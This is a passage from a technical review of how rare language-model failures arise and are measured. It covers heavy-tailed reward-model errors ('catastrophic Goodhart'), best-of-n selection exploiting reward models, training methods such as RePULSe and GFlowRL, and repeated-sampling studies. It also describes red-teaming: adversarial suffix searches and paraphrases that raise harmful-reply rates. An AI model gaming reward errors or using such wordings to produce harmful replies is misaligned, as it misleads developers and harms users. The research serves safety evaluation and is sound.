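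An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa and colleagues show that if a heavy-tailed error makes the reward heavy-tailed, some distributions have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from π0 arbitrarily close to zero, while their true quality is no better than π0's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

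For example, suppose errors follow a power law, where the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A model that produces an error above 1,000 once in 100 completions gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. A model that produces an error above a million once in 100,000 completions also gains at least 10 points, but its KL divergence is only about 0.0003. If this chance were e^(−t), the KL divergence would be about 10 for both models.

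The model with errors above a million behaves almost exactly like π0 in the other 99,999 completions. Its ordinary failures are as common as before, but it also has a new kind of failure, so rare that a 1,000-prompt test would probably miss it. The developer would see no sign of this failure in the high average reward or the low KL divergence.

The theorem proves only that such distributions exist, not that they are likely to arise in practice. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more probably increase the reward and the KL divergence together, which might still improve quality. A bounded reward prevents the effect, but clipping a reward can cause other problems if large gains and losses are real, as in stock trading.

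They also tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 completions from a chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for extreme scores found only modest ones. Using the search's best string in 1% of completions would raise the average reward by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny part of all possible strings, so it doesn't rule out more extreme scores.

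Light tails are not enough if the error depends on quality, and Kwa and colleagues expect that it usually does. In their example, quality is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of quality. The error has a variance of 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero elsewhere. Among completions that score above 4, mediocre ones with lucky errors outnumber excellent ones by hundreds to one. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore brings average quality back to zero. They suggest that such dependence explains why earlier researchers saw true quality fall when they trained too hard against small reward models.

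### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, build objects such as molecules piece by piece. They are trained to make the probability of generating each finished object proportional to a positive reward R. Researchers use them to get a variety of good candidates instead of many copies of the best one. Even a perfectly trained GFlowNet can produce mostly poor objects if the poor ones sufficiently outnumber the good ones.

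If a million objects have reward 1 and a hundred have reward 1,000, the low group has a total reward of 1,000,000 and the high group 100,000. Sampling in proportion to reward therefore takes 91% of draws from the low group. Squaring the reward before training lowers this share to about 1%, and cubing it lowers the share to about 1 in 100,000.

The formula is again reward-weighted sampling, with r = log R, 1/β as the power, and a reference distribution that gives every object the same probability. This uniform reference explains the poor result. A language model's π0 already gives senseless text little probability, but a GFlowNet with no such reference starts from a population that is 99.99% poor. Raising the power has the same drawback as lowering β. If one poor object is mistakenly given a reward of 10,000, it makes up about 0.9% of draws before the rewards are cubed and 91% after. All these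 shares assume perfect training, and how close real GFlowNets come to them has to be measured by experiment.

### A finite number of candidates

No one can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible reply. *Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) approximates π* by drawing k candidates from π0 and choosing one at random with weights exp(r/β), where r is a predicted reward. As k grows, the distribution of the chosen reply approaches π*.

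With few candidates, ordinary failures are more common than under π*, because weighting by reward can't help when every candidate is bad. For a 1% base failure rate and Δ/β = 5, two candidates give 23 failures per 100,000, four give about 9, and ten give 7.6, compared with 6.8 under π*. A prompt that fails half the time needs more candidates. Four candidates are all bad 6.25% of the time, while π* would fail 0.67% of the time.

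For overrated failures the effect is the opposite, because a small set of candidates seldom contains one. In the table's last column, at Δ/β = 10, π* has a failure rate of 18%, compared with about 0.1% when choosing among 100 candidates and about 6.6% among 10,000. A test with 100 candidates per prompt would therefore be little help in predicting the failure rate of a product that used 10,000, even on identical prompts. One can sample from π* exactly by drawing candidates one at a time and accepting each with a probability proportional to exp(r/β), but in this example that would take about 18,000 draws per reply.

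Sequential Monte Carlo steering applies the weights while the replies are still being written. The software starts with, for example, 100 partial replies and extends each by a few tokens drawn from π0. It weights each by how promising it looks, copies those with high weights, drops those with low weights, and repeats the process. Once the replies are finished, it corrects their weights for those already applied and draws one reply in proportion to the corrected weights. Under standard conditions, the distribution of the drawn reply also approaches π* as the number of partial replies grows, and the method uses less computation on unpromising openings.

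To target π*, the software should weight each opening by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways π0 might finish it, which it can only estimate. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, instead train a scorer to predict the average reward, which is the right quantity for their token-by-token objective. The two approaches can give very different weights. Suppose Δ/β = 10. If half of an opening's continuations are bad, its weight relative to a safe opening is 0.5 using the average of exp(r/β) and 0.007 using the average reward. If instead one continuation in a thousand is overrated by Δ and the rest are good, the weights are 23 and 1.01. Targeting π* accurately therefore favours openings that can lead to overrated failures, well before those failures appear in the text.

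Mudgal and colleagues also test a simpler method that draws K continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeats until the reply ends. They report that it matches the reward of ordinary best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates. However, it protects less against overrated failures, because selection can make each block up to K times likelier and these factors multiply across blocks. With four candidates in each of ten blocks, a reply can become up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times likelier, compared with 4 times for ordinary best-of-4.

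Copying in sequential Monte Carlo steering can also make the candidates fail together. After several rounds, all 100 partial replies may share one opening. If that opening contains a false premise that the early scores missed, every candidate contains it too, and the chance that all of them fail is far higher than the p¹⁰⁰ for independent draws.

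## Experiments that change the training or the decoding

The formula for π* describes the result of perfect training. Real training uses only a limited sample of completions, so more of the tail may survive than the formula predicts.

### Failures that training stops seeing

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model draws several completions to a prompt and the reward scores them. An update then makes the completions with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. On average it moves the model's parameters in the direction of

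(r(x,y) − b) × ∇ log π(y|x)

where b is the average score and ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the parameters that raises the probability of y fastest.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that such an update directly lowers a bad completion's probability only if the model has just drawn that completion. Otherwise the probability falls only indirectly, because other completions gain probability at its expense or because the model generalises from similar bad completions that it did draw. As failures become rarer, the model gets fewer direct corrections. In one of the paper's experiments, the standard methods drew 400,000 completions during training. A failure with a constant probability of 1 in 1,000 would appear about 400 times in such a run, while a failure with a probability of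 one in a million would have a two-in-three chance of never appearing.

A toy calculation shows how strong the slowdown can be. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, the log-odds of a bad completion, and good completions score Δ higher than bad ones. If the model follows the average update exactly, a small bad probability p shrinks at a rate of about Δp². One factor of p appears because bad completions are a fraction p of the draws, and the other because a given change in log-odds moves a small probability less. Each tenfold cut therefore takes about ten times as long as the one before. If every update instead contained a bad completion and lowered the log-odds at a constant rate α, p would shrink at a rate of about αp, and each tenfold cut would take the same time.

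### Training a second model to find the failures

Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, tries to supply those bad completions. It trains a second language model, q, to imitate the distribution

σ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) exp(−c × r(x,y))

where c is a strength setting. This is reward-weighted sampling with the sign of the reward reversed, so low-reward completions become more common. The factor π(y|x) keeps the search on failures that the main model might plausibly produce, and since π is the model as it currently stands, the target moves as training proceeds. Each training step has four parts:

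1. The second model writes several completions to a prompt.
2. The software weights each completion by σ(y|x)/q(y|x), scaled so that the weights sum to 1. The weights correct for the differences between q and its target.
3. An update to q brings it closer to σ.
4. The main model draws its own completions for an ordinary reinforcement learning update, and the same update lowers the probability of the weighted completions from q.

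Zhao and colleagues train q with a loss that penalises it for missing parts of σ, because a q that covered only one kind of failure would leave the others uncorrected. They also tried a version that applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the bad completions, but it did poorly because it compared those completions with one another and raised the probability of the least bad ones.

The advantage in the toy calculation lasts only while most samples from σ are failures. The odds of failure under σ are exp(cΔ) times those under the main model, so once the main model's failure rate falls below about exp(−cΔ), even a perfect q produces mostly good completions.

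### A test with an exact answer

The first experiment used DistilGPT2, a small language model, with the single prompt "This man is a" and replies of at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. A reply counted as bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. Because replies were so short, Zhao and colleagues could compute the exact failure probability p(x) for this prompt by adding up the probability of every bad reply, which takes one calculation for the first token and about 50,000 for the second.

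Two standard methods quickly reduced the rate of low-quality outputs but then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it, to a much lower final level. The average reward was nearly identical for all the methods, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed this difference.

However, the word list covers only one kind of failure. By the end of training, the main model's typical replies were "member member" and "contributor contributor". These contain no swear words, but a grader looking for incoherence would have failed them.

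Adding a strong KL penalty (β = 10) brought back varied replies such as "good man" and "college professor". It also created a trade-off between the bad-output rate and the return, which is the average reward minus the KL penalty. π* has the highest possible return but still produces some bad replies, so any model that produces fewer must have a lower return. At similar returns, RePULSe reached lower bad-output probabilities than a standard method with an extra penalty on low rewards.

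In principle, removing rare failures reduces a model's return very little. By the earlier formula, the return falls short of the best possible by β × KL(π‖π*). If π* fails 68 times in a million, removing every failure and rescaling the rest lowers the return by about 0.00007β. Larger losses must come from updates that also disturb good completions. When Zhao and colleagues searched over settings, too high an α reduced the average return too much.

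### Longer replies and ordinary prompts

Two further experiments used 20,000 training prompts, a mix of harmful requests and ordinary ones.

| | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum reply length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL penalty, β | 0.2 | 2 |
| Usual range of rewards | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 |
| Bad output | reward below −5 | reward below −7 |
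| Test completions per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

In both experiments, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and the share of bad outputs on new prompts. In the smaller experiment, the advantage appeared mainly where bad outputs were rarest. Zhao and colleagues also measured severity as the average return of the worst 0.01% of completions in the smaller experiment and the worst 0.3% in the larger one, and the results were similar.

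These experiments measure rare failures, but not the one-in-a-million failures that the paper's opening argument concerns. The lowest nonzero failure rate that a run's test could record was 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 10,000. The grader is the reward model used in training with a threshold applied, so it would pass any harmful reply that the reward model overrates. Zhao and colleagues set the thresholds low enough that most outputs below them were egregiously bad. Nonsensical or irrelevant replies usually scored above the thresholds and were not counted as failures.

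They also attacked the trained models by searching for a string of ten tokens that would produce a bad output when added to a harmful request. An attack succeeded if any of 1,000 completions fell below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but the test covered only ten requests.

RePULSe needs completions from two models, which roughly doubles the computing time per step. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave every method the same total number of completions, so the main model got half as many updates under RePULSe. RePULSe still did better than the standard methods, probably because training had nearly converged and extra updates improved those methods only modestly. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer to converge, RePULSe did much worse than the standard methods, which got twice as many updates.

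Both models are far smaller than those behind popular chatbots. A larger, better-trained model may produce so few failures that q has little to learn from, and the original problem would then recur in training q. A capable q would also be dangerous if it leaked, because it would be trained to produce harmful text.

### GFlowNets that draw too many poor objects

GFlowNets, which aim to draw each object in proportion to its reward, have a related difficulty. In *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023) built biological design tasks small enough that they could list every possible object. They could then compute the correct distribution of rewards and compare it with the rewards of the objects a GFlowNet drew.

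The average reward started well below the correct value and rose very slowly. In some cases it had still not reached that value after tens of thousands of training rounds. An untrained network spreads its probability widely, and most possible objects are poor, so training has to remove a great deal of probability from them. In a large space, training can visit only a tiny fraction of the objects, and the probabilities of the others depend on how well the network generalises. Raising the reward to a power, the usual way to favour good objects, moves the target distribution even further from the network's initial one.

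Shen and colleagues cite an earlier molecule task on which the logarithm of an object's probability rose by only 0.58, instead of the correct 1, for each unit of log reward. At that rate, an object with 1,000 times the reward is only about 55 times as likely. In the earlier example of a million objects with reward 1 and a hundred with reward 1,000, the objects with reward 1 would make up 99.5% of draws, compared with 91% under perfect training. Users may not notice, because they rarely know what the correct average would be.

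The proposed remedy, prioritised replay, keeps every object seen so far and trains on batches that over-represent high-reward objects. It raises the probability of good outputs and so lowers that of poor ones indirectly, whereas RePULSe lowers the probability of bad outputs directly. Shen and colleagues report up to a tenfold improvement from their changes to training, which include prioritised replay, a new training objective and a new way for the network to represent its choices. They compared average rewards and the fit of the whole reward distribution, so their evidence bears more directly on the tail than a count of good objects would.

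*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models, with the same exponentially weighted target distribution as π*. Matching that distribution requires the normalising constant Z(x), which an earlier method, FlowRL, estimates with a small additional network. Liu and colleagues found that average accuracy on reasoning problems was slightly higher when they replaced this network's output with random noise (36.2%, compared with 35.6%). The network also made training unstable, with very large gradients in 55 of 421 updates. GFlowRL instead estimates Z(x) from the completions already drawn for each prompt, and Liu and colleagues report stable training on models with up to 235 billion parameters.

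The main results of *GFlowRL* are averages, such as accuracy in mathematics and a rating of 2048 on the programming site Codeforces. They don't show whether low-reward completions are as rare as the target distribution requires. Liu and colleagues prove that the target is a fixed point of the basic form of their objective, but they note that training is not guaranteed to reach it. The loss is also computed only on completions the model has sampled, so Zhao and colleagues' argument about unseen failures should also apply to *GFlowRL*.

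### Where best-of-n stops helping

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, so researchers can draw a large pool of completions once and calculate the result for every n up to the pool's size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that a larger n may make it easier to find outputs that exploit a reward model's errors. Two papers from October 2026 measured how often that happens on problems with checkable answers.

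Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used 10,000 completions for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs in mathematics and programming, and scored them with six reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings, accuracy rose and then fell as n, the number of completions to choose from, increased.

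Their explanation is a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Correct answers start with the higher mean, but the top wrong score grows faster if wrong answers have the larger σ. It catches up at about

n* = exp( (μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_correct)²) )

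Suppose the mean scores of correct and wrong answers differ by 1, and the scores of correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the scores of wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7; if it is 1.25, n* is about 3,000. Whether best-of-100 is safe therefore depends on a small difference in spread, which comparing average scores would not reveal.

Yano and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule that doesn't need to be given the correct answers. The rule fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the higher one as the scores of correct answers, and stops drawing once n passes the estimated n*. With the reward model most prone to the problem, the rule improved accuracy and saved computation where extra draws did harm, but did not improve accuracy elsewhere.

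Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, looked for the peak more systematically. They drew 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems, and used a public collection with 32 answers per prompt on five tasks. The table shows the n with the highest accuracy and how far accuracy falls from that n to the largest n tested.

| Reward model and task | Best n | Largest n | Loss in accuracy (percentage points) |
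|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B, mathematics | 64 | 256 | 0.5 (could be chance) |
| Tulu-3 8B, mathematics, question hidden | 4 | 256 | 6.0 |
| Eurus-RM-7B, code | 2 | 32 | 5.9 |
| Nemotron-340B, code | 1 | 32 | 7.6 |
| Starling-7B, code | 1 | 32 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B, code | 1 | 32 | 17.1 |

For the last three, any selection by score was worse than picking an answer at random. Most combinations of task and reward model did not have this problem. When the reward models saw both question and answer, none of the mathematics results showed a statistically clear decline up to n = 256. In the public collection, the top-scoring answers were worse than average in 6 of 65 combinations, all on the same set of short programming problems. The decline with the question hidden may be an artefact, because it disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question and the chat format stayed the same.

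A reward model can rank pairs of answers well and still fail at large n. In a simulation where poor answers had the noisiest scores, Gui and colleagues found a decline even though the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly. On the real data, however, ranking accuracy predicted which combinations would benefit from a limit on n about as well as their own measure, which uses only the highest scores.

Best-of-n sampling makes any completion at most n times as likely. At n = 32, a fault confined to the top 1 in 10,000 of scores can therefore shift accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points. For this reason, Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest n tested.

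Both papers measured average correctness. The share of wrong answers is technically a tail rate, with "wrong" as the quality threshold, but wrong answers to these problems are common. The 95% interval for the 6-point loss runs from 3.2 to 8.8 points, which is so wide that an increase in a harmful output from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 could easily go undetected.

### The dispute over min-p

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen et al., 2024) introduced min-p truncation and reported better quality and diversity than top-p and other samplers, especially at higher temperatures. The evidence included benchmark scores and human ratings.

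Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined that evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. They reported that the human study had left out some of its data and misapplied its statistical tests, and that a corrected analysis showed no advantage for min-p. They also ran the benchmarks over many more settings. Trying more settings can raise a sampler's best score by luck alone, so they compared samplers given the same number of tries and found that min-p did not beat the alternatives. The original researchers responded with a new human study, which the critics interpreted as further evidence against an advantage.

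The disputed results are averages, so neither side has shown how well min-p prevents rare bad outputs. Two samplers with equal benchmark accuracy could still differ tenfold in how often a reply becomes nonsense, if this happens with both in fewer than one in a thousand replies.

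## Experiments that sample the same prompt many times

To learn how failures are distributed over prompts, researchers can leave a model unchanged and draw many completions of each prompt.

### Ten thousand replies to each harmful request

The earlier Llama-3.1-8B example comes from a larger experiment. Angell and colleagues gave the same 313 harmful requests to five small, safety-trained open models. The requests contained no jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around safety training. Each model produced about 3 million completions, 10,000 per request.

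| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the last column, a request counts once whether it produced one harmful reply or 10,000, so the column is not a tail rate. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 232 requests count. From the column alone, the share of all completions that were harmful could be anywhere from about 7 in 100,000, if each of those requests had exactly one harmful reply, to 74%, if every reply to them was harmful. The column also depends on the number of draws. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per draw has a 1% chance of counting after 100 draws and a 63% chance after 10,000.

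False alarms from the grader could also inflate the figures in this column. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would make 63% of perfectly safe requests count. Olmo-3-7B's 17.9% suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on its replies.

More draws can change which model looks safer. With few draws, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 draws per request the order reversed. This can happen when one model has small failure probabilities on many requests and the other has large ones on fewer. Suppose model A fails on 0.1% of draws for every request, while model B fails on half of draws for 10% of requests and never on the rest. After one draw per request, A has failed on about 0.1% of requests and B on 5%. After 10,000 draws, A has failed on nearly all of them and B on only 10%. B's tail rate is still 50 times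 A's, so ranking models by the last column can make the one with more failures look safer.

Angell and colleagues also looked at sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, using small sets of leading but harmless questions. In both models they tested, sycophantic replies were much rarer than hallucinations.

The researchers chose prompts on which failures were common enough to count, and they note that a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of producing either problem. None of the prompts came from live traffic. The models were far smaller than those behind popular chatbots, and they answered single messages without reasoning at length first. The results are good evidence that safety training can leave small failure probabilities on many harmful requests, but they don't measure how often any chatbot's users encounter such failures.

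### The same request in other words

People rarely word the same request the same way, so Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3, an xAI model, for 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests on biosecurity, which left 309. They estimated p(x) for every paraphrase with importance sampling, which works for probabilities too small to measure by direct counting.

The probability of a harmful answer depended heavily on wording. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated probability of about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 2 in 10,000 and 45%. Someone could therefore retry the original wording on Qwen2.5-7B for hours and get only refusals, even though a slightly different sentence would often get a harmful answer.

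A benchmark usually contains one wording of each request. In the Llama example, the average failure rate over the 25 paraphrases is at least 1.1%, because the worst paraphrase alone contributes that much. If users chose among these paraphrases equally often, a benchmark with only the original wording would underestimate the failure rate for this request by a factor of more than 80,000.

That example compares one wording with the worst of 25, so some gap would appear even if the original were typical. The experiment doesn't establish that paraphrasing usually raises the risk. Some paraphrases also changed the request slightly, and one published example drops the second of two questions.

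Direct sampling supports the main finding. For each request in a subset of 100, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 replies to the original and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% with the original to 61% with the paraphrase for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. Direct sampling cannot check the smallest estimates, which are as low as 5 in a trillion.

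### Succeeding every time

Researchers who study ordinary tasks often ask how likely a system is to succeed on every attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this called pass^k. It tests agents, language models that act through software tools, on customer-service tasks such as returning an order or changing a flight, with a second language model playing the customer. A run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer all the required information.

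Pass^k is the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. In terms of the failure probability p(x),

pass^k = average of (1 − p(x))^k

Subtracting pass^k from 1 gives the expected share of tasks with at least one failure in k runs. The table of harmful requests shows this share for k = 10,000. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs, so it rises with k while pass^k falls.

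An agent with a 90% success rate can have very different values of pass^8:

| How the 90% arises | pass^8 |
|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, the others 80% of the time | 58% |
| 90% of tasks always succeed, the others never | 90% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single runs of the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight runs of a task, was about 25%. Pass^8 would be 2% if every task had a 61% chance of success, and 61% if each task always had the same outcome. The tasks must therefore differ a lot in difficulty, but on many of them the agent succeeds on some runs and fails on others.

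Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for a task with c successes in n runs by counting the groups of k runs that contain only successes and dividing by the total number of groups of k. With 9 successes in 10 runs, 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight contain only successes, so the estimate is 20%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power would give 43%, but this method overestimates on average because chance variation in the observed rate raises the average of its eighth power.

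*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated runs of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 87 tasks. Single runs passed 19.3% of the time, and five runs in a row all passed 13.8% of the time. If all tasks were equally hard, the second figure would be about 0.03%. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once and 12 of those every time.

The variance of the scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. If the 87 tasks are a random sample from a larger set, the earlier formula for the variance of an estimated rate gives the average score a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points with one run per task and about 4.2 points with five. Repeats therefore did little to improve the estimate of the average, though they did reveal which successes were unreliable. Even that result was unstable, since scores varied between runs on 25.3% of the 87 tasks, but on 46% in a separate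 set of runs on 50 of those tasks with the same configuration.

An overall score can stay steady across runs while results on individual tasks change, because new failures and new successes cancel out. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports modest variation in the overall results of three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on planning and optimisation problems. The largest standard deviation was 6.5 percentage points, for the pass rate on easy tasks. These totals alone don't show whether the same tasks failed each time.

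### Conversations that go wrong

Benchmarks usually put the whole task in one message, but users often add details as they go. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects variation between runs. They split 600 instructions into pieces, using six kinds of task that included programming, arithmetic and summarising. A language model playing the user revealed at most one piece per turn. They ran each instruction ten times in each setting with 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

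For each instruction, aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instruction lowered the average score by 39%. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, to an average gap of about 50 points out of 100. Four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers. For these, a 50-point average gap means that the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on roughly half of the instructions.

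When the pieces of the instruction arrived together as a list in one message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Laban and colleagues found that models guessed at missing details, answered too early, and then relied on their own wrong answers. A bad token can do similar damage within a single reply. Restating all the pieces at the end raised GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 93.0 when given the full instruction at the start.

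Lowering the temperature reduced unreliability much less in conversation than with complete instructions. GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 points at temperature 1 to 2.8 at temperature 0 with complete instructions, but only from 41.0 to 29.7 in conversation, even with the simulated user's temperature also at 0. Small numerical differences remain at temperature 0, and one changed token in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

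The effect was absent in a translation test, where each new piece could be translated separately, but it appeared when an instruction was split into just two parts. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than their simulations, because the simulated users always supplied everything needed and never gave up. But the simulation also made every user hold back details, which many real users don't do. The effect on a live rate therefore depends on how often conversations start with an incomplete request. The unreliability measure is also of little use for studying rare failures, since a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs barely affects the 10th percentile.

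*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeated the comparison on systems that look up documents before answering. Unreliability rose for all ten models (by 5.1 to 7.8 points with one way of forming the search query), while the best runs stayed about as good. Without documents, the best runs got worse and unreliability stayed the same. Splitting an instruction can therefore lower quality in all runs or mainly make bad runs worse, depending on the system.

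### Whether newer models are more consistent

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ran 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench five times each. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them. A wrong answer key can make a correct agent fail on every run, and the results then look the same as when the model always gets the task wrong.

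They scored consistency on each task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if every run has the same outcome, even if they all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which combines consistency with measures such as resistance to paraphrasing. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

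On the project's online dashboard, accuracy rose from 60.3% in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 79.5% in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, but consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829. These figures match what three runs of each task, rather than five, would produce if outcomes were mixed on six of the 26 tasks for GPT-5.2 and on five for GPT-5.5. The whole difference in consistency may therefore come from one task.

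Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever a model allowed it, so much of the variation came from numerical effects and server load. They warn that this may overstate reliability at higher temperatures. They also tried paraphrases with typos and abbreviations, and models differed substantially in their sensitivity to these. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 kept 87% of its accuracy and GPT-5.5 lost none. This measure compares averages, so it can miss a paraphrase that makes a model fail one task if another paraphrase makes it pass a different one.

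*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found a much larger gain in consistency from a stronger model. It ran two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times on each case to test how well they found the causes of software failures. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, but Sol solved 7–8% of cases on some runs and missed them on others, compared with 32–36% for Luna. Whether more capable models are also more consistent thus seems to depend on the task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 agent runs, reports that reliability falls faster than linearly as tasks become longer and more complex.

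Three or five runs per task can reveal only fairly common failures. A task with a 1% failure probability has a 95% chance of passing five times in a row, which would give it a perfect consistency score.

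## Counting failures: sample sizes and grader errors

The direct way to measure a tail rate is to draw completions, grade each one, and divide the failures by the total. If the n completions are independent and the true rate is ε, the estimate has a standard error of

√(ε(1 − ε)/n)

For rare failures, the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate ε is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. Ten failures give a relative error of about 32%, and a hundred give 10%. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about a million completions to see a hundred failures.

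The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly when failures are few. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead. After k failures, its lower end is the failure rate at which k or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would.

| Failures in 100,000 completions | Usual interval (per 100,000) | Clopper–Pearson interval (per 100,000) |
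|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 80.4 to 119.6 | 81.4 to 121.6 |

### When a test finds no failures

If the true failure rate is ε, all n completions pass with probability (1 − ε)^n. This probability is 5% when ε is about 3/n, so a test with no failures gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, a result known as the rule of three. (The table uses 3.7 instead of 3 because its intervals leave 2.5% at each end.) To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a tester therefore needs about 300,000 completions without a failure.

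Even a good model may fail such a test. A model whose true failure rate is half the limit has a 22% chance of producing 300,000 clean completions, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. A test that allows one failure needs about 474,000 completions for the same bound. The tester has to choose between these plans in advance, because extending the test after a failure gives a bad model extra chances to pass.

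Confirming the limit of one in a trillion suggested earlier for toxic-gas instructions would take 3 trillion completions without a failure, so rates that low need other estimators.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of prompts the tester sampled. If 1% of live messages are in a language missing from the test, the model could pass the test yet fail on all of those messages, for a live failure rate of at least 1%. If the grader catches only half of all failures, a clean test bounds the true rate at 6/n instead of 3/n. If the grader misses every failure of a certain kind, such as invented citations, a clean test gives no bound on that kind.

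### More prompts or more draws

The rule of three assumes independent completions, which repeated draws of the same prompt are not. For m prompts with k completions each, the variance formula from the comparison of Even and Lumpy can be written as

(1/m)[Var p(x) + E p(x)(1 − p(x))/k]

The second term is there because the share of failures among k draws of one prompt varies around p(x) with a variance of p(x)(1 − p(x))/k. Without the division by k, the two terms in the brackets add up to ε(1 − ε). If ρ is the share of that total that comes from differences between prompts, the formula becomes

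ε(1 − ε)/(mk) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for mk independent completions, and the second is the penalty for repeating prompts.

For example, suppose one prompt in 1,000 fails on 10% of draws and the rest never fail. The tail rate is 1 in 10,000 and ρ is about 0.1. With 1,000 prompts and 100 draws of each, the penalty is 10.9, so the 100,000 completions provide only as much information as about 9,200 independent ones. The sample also has a 37% chance of containing no risky prompt. In that case the test would find no failures, and applying the rule of three to all 100,000 completions would give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, less than a third of the true rate. Counting each prompt as a single trial gives a bound of 3 in 1,000, which is valid but loose.

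Repeats are worthwhile if new prompts are expensive. When obtaining a prompt costs c times as much as drawing and grading one completion, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from about

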